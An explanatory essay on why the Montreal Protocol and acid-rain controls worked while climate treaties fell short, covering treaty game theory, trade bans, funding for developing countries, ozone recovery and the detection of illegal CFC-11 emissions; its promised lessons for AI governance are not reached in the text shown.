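# International pollution agreements: why ozone and acid rain controls worked, why climate agreements fell short, and what carries over to AI

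## Shared pollution and why countries hold back

Transboundary pollution starts in one country and harms others. Sulphur dioxide from a power station falls as acid rain on a neighbouring country's forests. Salt that enters the Rhine upstream reaches waterworks downstream. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne has the same effect on the climate whichever country it came from. Governments deal with such problems mostly by treaty. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, put the number of multilateral agreements at close to 200 in the late 1990s, with many more between pairs of countries. Some of these treaties changed their members' behaviour and others changed it very little. People who want international limits on advanced artificial intelligence now look to them for models.

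A government can tax, fine or shut down a polluter inside its own country, but nobody has that power over countries themselves. A country that suffers from its neighbour's smoke may go to the International Court of Justice. However, according to a text on environmental treaties by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the court cannot force the accused state to defend itself or to accept a penalty if it loses.

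For some shared resources, states got around this by giving the resource an owner. Iceland extended its claim over coastal fishing grounds from four miles to twelve in 1958, fifty in 1972 and two hundred in 1975. Other countries eventually recognised the claim, so Iceland could keep foreign boats out and manage the cod itself. No country can do the same with air, or with a small sea where pollution from every shore mixes, so the countries that share them have to reach an agreement.

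Agreement is hard because the country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost of the cut, while every country shares the benefit. Each country therefore does best by what economists call free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' cuts without making any. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, and Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to do its share alone. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, none of the four did so, and by 2004 world emissions had risen by 32 per cent.

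### How a treaty comes to bind

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. States negotiate a text and then sign it, but signing usually does not bind them to it. When a treaty requires ratification, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process. It also obliges the state, in good faith, to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. By later ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, the state accepts it as binding. Even then, the treaty is not legally binding until its entry into force, as DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines the term. This normally happens once a set number of states have ratified the treaty. A state that has ratified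 a treaty in force is a party to it.

Parties to a treaty must carry out what they agreed to, an old legal rule called *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Models of climate cooperation, such as the one in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, rely on this rule when they assume that countries can commit themselves. The rule has a large gap because a party may withdraw after giving enough notice, which ends its duty to comply. Among climate treaties, Canada left the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and the United States has left the 2015 Paris Agreement.

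Negotiators often build an agreement in two parts. A framework convention states a general aim and imposes few duties, which makes it easy to join. A protocol is a later treaty under the convention that sets specific duties. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 aims to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and its Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrial countries. Each protocol must be ratified separately, so a country can join the convention but not a protocol that would cost it money, as the United States did with Kyoto.

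### Ten identical countries

In a small example of this difficulty, ten identical countries share one atmosphere, and each either cuts its pollution or does not. A cut costs the country that makes it 5.5 and gives all ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1 each. The example follows a standard model that Hong and Karp (2012) set out in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* and credit to Barrett.

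A country that cuts alone pays 5.5 and gets back 1, so it loses 4.5. Cutting loses it the same amount whatever the other nine do, because it benefits from their cuts either way. So no country cuts, and none gains anything. If all ten cut, each would pay 5.5 and get back 10, a gain of 4.5 each and 45 in total. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each player's best individual choice leads to a worse result for everyone than cooperation would.

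If the countries can form a treaty, each first decides whether to join. The members then decide together, and they cut pollution only if the benefit to the group exceeds the cost. Countries outside the treaty never cut. In a treaty with five members, each cut costs 5.5 and gives the group a benefit of 5, so no member cuts. With six members, the benefit rises to 6, so all six cut.

| Members | Do members cut? | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | World total |
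|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.5 | 6 | 27 |
| 7 | Yes | 1.5 | 7 | 31.5 |
| 8 | Yes | 2.5 | 8 | 36 |
| 9 | Yes | 3.5 | 9 | 40.5 |
| 10 | Yes | 4.5 | – | 45 |

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members choose to stay. A self-enforcing agreement is one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do. The treaty of ten fails this test. A country that leaves it still benefits from the cuts of the other nine, who keep cutting because they still gain from doing so, and its own gain rises from 4.5 to 9. Members of the treaties of nine, eight and seven would also gain by leaving. The treaty of six is self-enforcing. If one member leaves, the remaining five no longer find cutting worthwhile,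 so everyone's gain falls to zero and the leaver loses its 0.5. No outsider wants to join either, since its gain would fall from 6 to 1.5.

The stable treaty therefore has six members. A sixth country gains by joining a treaty of five. With fewer than five members, one more changes nothing, so the model needs the assumption that a country with nothing to gain or lose joins anyway. Without that assumption, treaties too small to do anything would also be stable. The six members make all the cuts and gain 0.5 each, or 3 in total, while the four outsiders gain 6 each. The combined gain is 27 out of a possible 45.

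A seventh country would lose 4.5 by joining, and the other nine would gain 1 each. If each of the nine paid it half a unit, that would cover its loss and still leave them better off. Economists call such a transfer a side payment. But each of the nine would rather the other eight paid, so countries would free-ride on the payments too.

The treaty of six holds because its members would want to carry out their threat to stop cutting if one left. The remaining five would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop. In the treaty of ten, the nine who remained would each give up 3.5 by stopping, so they would keep cutting. Barrett's central argument in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) is that a punishment deters only if the countries that have to inflict it would not prefer, when the time came, to renegotiate and drop it. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation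 of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review this theory alongside a rival one, which assumes that any departure ends the whole agreement. Under that assumption, a country that left the treaty of ten would fall from 4.5 to zero, so all ten would stay. Much of the theoretical dispute over how many countries can cooperate is about what a country expects the others to do after it leaves.

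In this model, the size of the stable treaty depends on the cost of a cut, not on the number of countries. With two hundred countries instead of ten, the stable treaty would still have six members and would capture 3 per cent of the possible gain. The stable treaty is also smaller when cuts cost less. With ten countries and a cost of 1.5, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the treaty stops at two and the world gains 17 out of a possible 85. At a cost of 9.5, all ten join, but the total gain is 5. Barrett (1998) concludes more generally that the world's roughly two hundred countries can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

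The same result holds when countries choose how much to cut, rather than only whether to cut. In another ten-country example from the FAO text, each further cut costs more than the last, and the stable treaty has three members. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out. The three-member treaty raises the world's total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

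The model assumes ten identical countries, but real countries differ. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) shows that when countries differ in population, a country gains by joining only if the other members together have no more than twice its own population. Large countries therefore have more reason to join than small ones, which helps to settle who the members would be. Karp and Zhao (2006), in *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, make a more basic objection, that the model's treaty commits members only to do whatever suits them jointly, while real treaties prescribe particular cuts. When the model's treaty prescribes a fixed cut, typically nobody joins. Karp and Zhao then add a clause that lets a member pay a fine instead of making an unexpectedly expensive cut, and at some levels of the fine every country signs. Grabisch and colleagues likewise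 find that a charge for leaving can enlarge the stable treaty. These changes don't eliminate free-riding, as Karp and Zhao acknowledge, but they show that the number six depends on the model's rules. Treaty writers can change such rules, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer by banning trade with outsiders.

### Participation, compliance and depth

Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must attract broad participation from the countries that matter, ensure that members comply, and do both while requiring a real change in behaviour. Researchers call this last property depth, meaning how far a treaty requires its members to go beyond what they would have done anyway.

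Getting one or two of these is easy, but getting all three is hard. In the ten-country world, a treaty that requires no cuts will have ten members and full compliance. The stable treaty of six requires deep cuts, and its members comply, but four countries stay out. A treaty could also include all ten countries and require a cut from each without any penalty, but a member that quietly did nothing would then gain 9 instead of 4.5. Trying to fix one problem tends to create another. If negotiators add stiff penalties, governments that fear them will ask for softer limits.

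The Framework Convention on Climate Change was Barrett's example of an agreement that met two of the three tests. In 2008 only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had not joined it, and compliance was perfect, but it did not require its parties to reduce their emissions.

States mostly comply with their environmental treaties, but scholars disagree about what this shows. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states comply because they respect the norm that treaties bind, so sanctions are largely irrelevant. The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues answered that states comply because their treaties require so little. Barrett (1998) tried to settle the dispute by assuming that the Chayeses were right about the norm. Even if every party keeps its word, no norm obliges a state to join a treaty, and deep cooperation among many countries still fails. Conversely, a threat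 strong enough to stop countries leaving will also stop them cheating, because the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, is less sure that countries will automatically comply once they join an agreement. A country decides once, openly, whether to join, but it decides every day whether to comply. If it cheats, it keeps benefiting from other countries' cuts until someone notices. On this view, the hard part is detecting cheating, so compliance will depend on how easy the pollution is to observe.

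Trade agreements pass all three tests more easily. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization, which administers world trade rules, ruled against them and allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU drew up tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state President Bush needed in the coming election. In December 2003, shortly before the EU tariffs were due to start, Bush lifted the steel tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that trade runs between pairs of countries, so an injured country can punish the offender and nobody else. By contrast, a country that resumes polluting to punish a free-rider hurts every country that kept its promise.

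### Measuring what a treaty did

Depth is the hardest of the three to observe, because it compares actual emissions with what they would have been without the treaty. Suppose a treaty limits a country to 100 units, but the country was already on course to emit 90 because its old factories were closing. It will comply fully without the treaty having reduced its emissions. Supporters and critics of the Paris Agreement both measure it against a forecast or a goal, but Barrett notes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that "business as usual is never observed".

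Researchers have to estimate what a member's emissions would have been without the treaty. Comparing its emissions before and after it joined attributes to the treaty any cuts caused by recessions or switches from coal to gas. Comparing members with outsiders can also mislead, since the countries that join may be the ones that already meant to cut. Synthetic control is a method for getting a closer estimate. The researcher searches for a weighted mix of countries outside the treaty (say, half of one, a third of another and a sixth of a third) whose emissions closely tracked the member's in the years before the treaty. The mix then stands in for the member without the treaty. If the member's emissions fall from 100 to 70 over the next decade while the mix's fall from 100 to 80, the estimated effect is a cut of 10, not 30. The researcher can check this by running the same procedure on countries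 that never joined. If gaps of 10 appear there as well, the result may be chance.

The method has weaknesses that matter especially for pollution. It assumes that the treaty didn't affect countries outside it. Leakage, the movement of polluting production from countries with limits to countries without them, breaks that assumption. If a factory emitting 5 units moves from the member to an outsider that makes up the entire comparison mix, the gap between the two widens by 10 units, although world emissions haven't changed. Cleaner technology can also spread to outsiders, making the treaty look less effective than it is. And when almost every country has joined a treaty, hardly any outsiders remain for the comparison mix, so researchers have to model what would have happened without the treaty.

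## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen, and the layer, which lies in the stratosphere between about 11 and 50 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Every member of the United Nations is a party to the protocol, and the parties have almost entirely stopped making the chemicals it controls. Unlike the simple ten-country treaty, the protocol included a ban on trade with outsiders and payments to poorer members. But the ozone problem was cheap to solve, and some countries would have acted without any treaty. How much credit the protocol deserves depends on whether its trade ban and payments mattered more than these favourable circumstances.

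### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers put them into refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift for decades until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, then reacts with more ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

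At that time the United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, press coverage led Americans to quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US government banned most CFC aerosols, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, responded in 1980 with a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity. The cap did not restrain its factories because they had so much spare capacity.

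When talks on a protocol began, each side proposed its own domestic rule for the whole world. The United States and its allies wanted a ban on aerosols, which would have added no costs for them, and the Community wanted a capacity cap, which it already met. Neither gave way, so in March 1985 governments signed only a framework convention, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but not to cut CFCs. The researcher Florian Jehn, who has reviewed the literature on the treaty, thinks this helped, because countries could settle how to share data before anything costly was at stake.

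Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units. A typical amount, 300 units, would form a layer three millimetres thick at sea-level pressure. Nobody had recorded less than 220 before 1979, and the "ozone hole" is the area where the reading is below 220. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). The discovery made the problem urgent, but no model had predicted the hole, and researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine caused it. The aircraft flights that answered the question were under way over Antarctica while the delegates met in Montreal.

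By then the chemical companies had begun to change sides. The American firm DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade and had dropped its search for substitutes around 1980. In September 1986 it came out in support of international limits. Sunstein attributes the shift in American industry to progress on safe substitutes. Jehn adds that DuPont was well placed to sell them once CFCs became illegal. The company needed a law because the substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would have bought them while CFCs stayed on the market. American firms also feared that their government would regulate them alone and leave the trade to European rivals such as Britain's ICI. In early March 1988 DuPont still refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. It reversed itself within the month, after a scientific panel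 found that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere too.

Inside the Reagan administration, the budget office doubted the case for strong controls, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured them. Sunstein reports that a study by the president's economic advisers settled the argument in the EPA's favour by finding lower costs and higher benefits than expected. The American negotiators then asked for a 95 per cent cut. The European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, wanted to wait for better evidence and offered a freeze. On 16 September 1987 they compromised on a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998, with a freeze from 1992 on halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Twenty-four countries and the Community signed.

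Within three years the protocol's limits looked too weak, because new assessments showed that chlorine in the stratosphere would keep rising even if every country complied. In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

### The American calculation

The EPA had put a value on what the United States stood to gain. Its figures, as Sunstein gives them, are in billions of 1985 dollars:

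| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol takes effect | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The estimate of benefits rests on a health forecast that runs to 2165. The agency expected more than five million skin cancer deaths and more than 25 million cataract cases without controls, and 200,000 deaths and two million cataracts with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Most of the people in the forecast were not yet born, so the estimated value of the benefits depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits. The agency used a low rate. A benefit a century away keeps about 14 per cent of its value at a rate of 2 per cent, but less than 1 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent.

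Sunstein grants that the numbers are open to question and that the EPA may have wanted the agreement to look good, but only a huge error would change the conclusion. The EPA estimated the benefit of acting alone at 65 times the cost, so even if it had overstated the benefit twentyfold, the benefit would still have been about three times the cost. The EPA's cost estimate proved too high, because companies found cheaper substitutes than it had expected.

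On these figures, the United States expected to get back $65 for every $1 it spent acting alone, so it had no reason to free-ride and did not face the prisoners' dilemma of the ten-country world. It still had a strong reason to bring other countries in, since their cuts were worth another $2,202 billion to it. European governments, looking at the same science, had not reached the same view of their own interests, and poor countries with few refrigerators had even less reason to do so.

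### Limits that tighten

The protocol sets yearly limits on each country's production and consumption of each group of chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80, whether or not anyone has used the gas yet. Governments can count tonnes at a few factories and ports much more easily than they can measure leaks from millions of refrigerators. Within a group, the protocol weights each tonne by how much ozone it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a common foam-blowing gas, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes. Because the limit applies to the group's weighted total, each country can give up the easiest uses first and keep the hardest to replace for longer.

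Every four years, the parties review the limits against new evidence. Three expert panels advise them, one on atmospheric science, one on the effects of ultraviolet light, and one on technology and costs. Many members of the technology panel come from the affected industries, so the parties hear which substitutes work from people who have tried them. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor the scientific review. The executive summary of the newest review is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a web page from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, lists the full version for the end of 2026.

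The parties can act on the panels' reports in two ways. To control a new chemical, they must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they can pass an adjustment, which needs no ratification. If they try for consensus and fail, a two-thirds majority is enough. The new limit binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Under the 1987 text, the majority had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption, which gave the big users a veto. The London meeting changed this, so the two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The 1990 and 1992 decisions to end CFC production sooner were adjustments.

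An adjustment to the protocol takes months, whereas 22 of the 198 parties had still not ratified the Kigali Amendment, which phases down the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, a decade after its adoption in 2016. A state that ratified the protocol in 1989 for a 50 per cent cut had, in effect, signed up to a total phase-out that its parliament never voted on. It could leave after giving notice, but it would then face the protocol's trade ban.

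The rules for members that miss their targets are mild. A case can begin when a country reports itself, another party reports it, or the secretariat finds a gap in its data. A committee of ten parties then proposes a solution to the annual meeting. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours announced that they could not end CFC production on time. The parties gave them a timetable, arranged international money on condition that they supplied data, and restricted where Russia could sell its CFCs. Russia closed its CFC production at the end of 2000. If help fails, the parties can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals. A suspended country is then in the same position as a non-member, and Barrett's theory says that compliance and participation should be linked in this way. Most cases are routine and involve late data or small overshoots.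 In November 2025 the parties adopted all nine decisions that the committee proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service on UN talks.

The Montreal Protocol worked less well when a chemical's users were well organised and had no substitute to sell. Farmers used methyl bromide, a poisonous gas, to sterilise soil, and growers in the United States lobbied to keep it. The parties had previously granted exemptions only for essential uses without a good alternative. According to Jehn, they allowed exemptions for methyl bromide whenever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", which delayed the phase-out by years. Research had already indicated that a ban would cause no such disruption, and none occurred.

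### The price of staying out

The protocol forbids its parties to trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it. Import bans began in 1990. Export bans followed in 1993, when the parties also had to stop importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing CFCs from those states. The protocol also provided for a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties dropped the idea as impractical because inspectors cannot tell from a finished board whether it was cleaned with CFCs. The bans do not apply to states outside the protocol that can show they meet its limits.

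The trade bans prevent leakage, because a company gains nothing by moving its CFC plant to a non-member country if it cannot ship the gas, or the refrigerators, back to its customers. The bans also punish countries for staying out, and members lose little by imposing them. Members of the ten-country treaty, by contrast, could punish a deserter only by harming themselves. A country that is phasing out CFCs already has reasons to keep foreign CFCs off its market, and its companies that make substitutes will insist on it.

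In the ten-country example, joining a treaty whose members are cutting pollution leaves a country 4.5 worse off than staying out. If members could impose a trade penalty of more than 4.5 on any outsider, joining would always be the better choice, and all ten would stay in. No single country can impose a penalty that large, because losing one trading partner hurts far less than losing all of them. Suppose that each member imposes a penalty of 0.6 on each outsider, at no loss to itself. The rest of the model is unchanged, so members still cut pollution only if there are at least six of them.

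| Other countries in the treaty | Gain from staying out | Gain from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.0 | 0.5 | Join |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | Stay out |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.5 | Stay out |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | Join |
| 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | Join |

With six or seven others in the treaty, a country outside it faces penalties of 3.6 or 4.2, less than the 4.5 it would lose by joining. With eight others in, the penalties are 4.8, so it is better off joining. The treaty is therefore stable either with the old six members, when no country wants to join or leave, or with all ten. A country that left the full treaty would receive 9 from the others' cuts but lose 5.4 in penalties, ending up with 3.6 instead of 4.5.

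Membership would not grow from six countries to ten on its own. The seventh country would lose 0.9 by joining and the eighth 0.3, so side payments totaling slightly more than 1.2 would bring both in, and the ninth and tenth would then join for their own benefit. Without the penalties, each of the four outsiders would need 4.5, or 18 in total, and the payments could never stop. With the penalties, the payments can end once all ten have joined. Another way to raise membership is to let the treaty take effect only when enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol could not start with just a few members, because it required eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption.

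### Time and money for developing countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their needs were growing, and they argued that others had caused the damage. Article 5 of the protocol let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year increase its use up to that level for ten years, then gave it another ten years to cut by half. Industrial countries could slightly exceed their own production limits to supply developing countries, which reduced the incentive to build new CFC factories there.

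The delay was not enough for the largest developing countries, so at the London meeting of 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it to cover what the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory has to replace its machinery to use a new coolant, the Fund pays the extra cost of the switch, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on its Executive Committee, so neither group can spend the money against the other's will. Three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. The US government at first refused to pay new money into such a fund, but gave way shortly before the London meeting and insisted that the Fund set no precedent for other treaties.

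The Fund started with $240 million for three years, a very small sum compared with the $2,202 billion that the EPA thought other countries' cuts were worth to the United States. Later budgets were larger, reaching a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026, however, the parties cut the budget to $695 million, and allAfrica reports that only $360 million of it is new money, with the rest carried over from earlier years. Most of the need now comes from replacing the substitutes for CFCs, some of which also damage ozone and many of which warm the climate.

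### Why India joined

India shows how the ban and the Fund worked on a country with little reason to join. Around 1990 it used roughly 0.01 kilograms of CFCs per person each year, and it did not sign in 1987. Yet the treaty could not succeed in the long run without it. If India's 850 million people had each used the 0.3 kilograms a year that the treaty allowed developing countries, they would have consumed about 250,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of world use in 1986. Indian companies had also built CFC plants and hoped to sell to other countries in Asia and the Middle East.

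At the London meeting India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, demanded money and access to the substitute technology, which a few Western firms held under patent. She got the Fund and a clause stating that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on receiving finance and technology. The donors set the first budget at $160 million and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991, and India joined in June 1992, about six months before the ban on exports to non-parties was due to start.

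The timing of India's accession is some evidence that the trade ban persuaded it to join. By 1992 most of the countries that Indian firms wanted to sell to had joined, so staying out would have closed the export market for which India had built its plants. But the ban had been in the text since 1987, and India ignored it until donors offered money. Because the ban and the funding were both in place when India joined, its accession cannot show what either would have done alone. It does fit the example above, in which a modest payment is enough because a penalty has already closed most of the gap.

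South Korea and Taiwan help to separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the Fund. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992 and did not draw on the Fund. Taiwan could not join or receive money because most states do not recognise it, but it still phased out CFCs on the industrial countries' schedule so that its exporters would escape the sanctions. The trade ban alone seems to have been enough for economies that depended on exports to members. The money probably mattered more in India, which exported much less.

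### The state of the ozone layer

KT Press reports that by 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls. That figure leaves out some sources of damage. Old refrigerators and building insulation still hold CFCs, which will leak out for decades. Nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from farming, also destroys ozone but is not covered by the protocol. Chemical plants may also make unlimited amounts of controlled substances as feedstocks, which they convert into other products. The parties allowed this on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that such emissions are slowing the recovery. In November 2025 a group of parties tried and failed to agree on what to do about feedstocks.

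CFCs last so long that their levels in the atmosphere fall only slowly after production is cut. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared. Weather changes the size of the hole much faster, as the last two years have shown.

In 2025 the Antarctic ozone hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres over its peak season, making it the fifth smallest since 1992 (NASA, 2025). The ozone deficit that year peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, a third more than in 2025, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing* (2026), and NASA ranked it the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring.

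The swing was caused by changes in the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that circles Antarctica in winter and traps cold air. In extreme cold, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their particles turn chlorine into a form that attacks ozone once sunlight returns in spring. The vortex was weaker and warmer than usual in August 2025. In 2026 it was unusually strong because the large weather systems that rise from below and disturb it were weak in August and September, as a NOAA scientist explains in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

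Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chlorine had stayed at its 2000 level. The two seasons differed by more than that, about 6.3 million square kilometres, so the size of the hole in any one year is poor evidence for or against the treaty. The hole's depth and timing are better indicators of the trend. Fakti's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026) reports that ozone over the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units in 2026, compared with a record low there of 92 in 2006. In recent years the hole has also been forming later in the season.

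WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In autumn 2026 scientists put Antarctic recovery later, in the 2070s. All of these dates assume that countries keep to the protocol's rules.

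The treaty also slowed global warming, though its negotiators hardly had that in mind. CFCs trap thousands of times more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) cites an estimate that the original controls will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimate that the treaty will avert 2.5°C by 2100. Of this, 0.85°C comes from protecting plants from stronger ultraviolet light, which would have damaged them and reduced the carbon they absorb. The estimate assumes that, without the treaty, use of these chemicals would have grown by 3 per cent a year, reaching nearly thirty times its 1987 level by 2100.

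### Whether the cuts would have come anyway

Estimates of this kind show what CFCs could have done, but they overstate what the treaty prevented, because no government would have let CFC use grow like that for a century while skin cancer spread. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied how much countries cut their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the protocol required any reduction. They found that the pattern matched what each country would choose for itself if it took the others' behaviour as given. Richer countries cut more, as the theory of voluntary provision predicts, and so did countries with more political freedom. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the protocol may have been more symbolic than cooperative, writing into law what its members were already prepared to do.

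The EPA's figures support them for the United States, which stood to gain 65 times its costs by acting alone and so did not need a treaty to make it act. DuPont's 1988 decision to leave the CFC business, two years before the parties agreed on a phase-out, is consistent with this.

Their data end in 1989, however, when the protocol required only a freeze, so they explain just the first part of the cuts. The treaty's defenders rest their case mainly on the total phase-out of the 1990s and the treaty's extension to countries that had barely started to use CFCs. Even the early cuts are hard to attribute to one cause. Governments were negotiating limits from the end of 1986 and signed them in September 1987, so a company that cut back in 1988 may have been acting in its own interest or preparing for a law it knew was coming. DuPont invested in substitutes partly because it expected the law to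 create buyers for them.

Murdoch and Sandler's finding about income is the best reason to think that the treaty mattered later. If rich countries cut CFCs early because they were rich enough to worry about skin cancer, then poorer countries would have held back, and it was their use that was growing. Without the treaty, they would have had cheap CFCs, rising demand for refrigerators and factories ready to supply them. Instead, they stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses by 2010, on the treaty's timetable. China, the largest producer among them, closed all but one of its remaining CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years early and with the Fund's money. Some factories in eastern China later went back to making CFC-11 illegally.

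## Illegal CFC-11 and the Kigali Amendment on HFCs

When factories in eastern China resumed producing CFC-11, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had been reporting almost no CFC output since 2010, and nobody had reason to doubt them. The other parties had to find out who was responsible and decide what to do. In 2016, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases warm the climate but do almost no harm to ozone. The illegal production tested whether the parties could detect violations, and the amendment tested whether the protocol's methods would work on a climate problem.

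### Finding the banned gas in the air

CFC-11 still supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Once production ends, emissions can come only from the "bank", the gas still held in old foams and equipment, which was roughly 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. As the bank drains, emissions should shrink and the concentration in the air should fall faster. Instead, the concentration measured at NOAA's remote stations fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, and by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

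Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used these readings to estimate emissions in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. The air held about 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2016, and sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly one part in 57 each year, or about 90,000 tonnes. But the total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions must have made up the other 67,000, which matches their estimate for 2014–2016. Their estimate for 2002–2012 was 54,000 tonnes a year, so annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter.

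A change in the winds could produce the same slowdown, by carrying less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it. Two other measurements suggested that winds were not the whole explanation. Most industry is in the northern hemisphere, so the air there holds slightly more CFC-11 than the air in the south, and that gap had widened by half. The gap did not widen in any simulation with constant emissions. In autumn air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the levels of several East Asian industrial gases had long risen and fallen together, but CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012. The researchers concluded that winds might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Demolition of old buildings could not explain the rest, because it would raise emissions first in rich countries, and American emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

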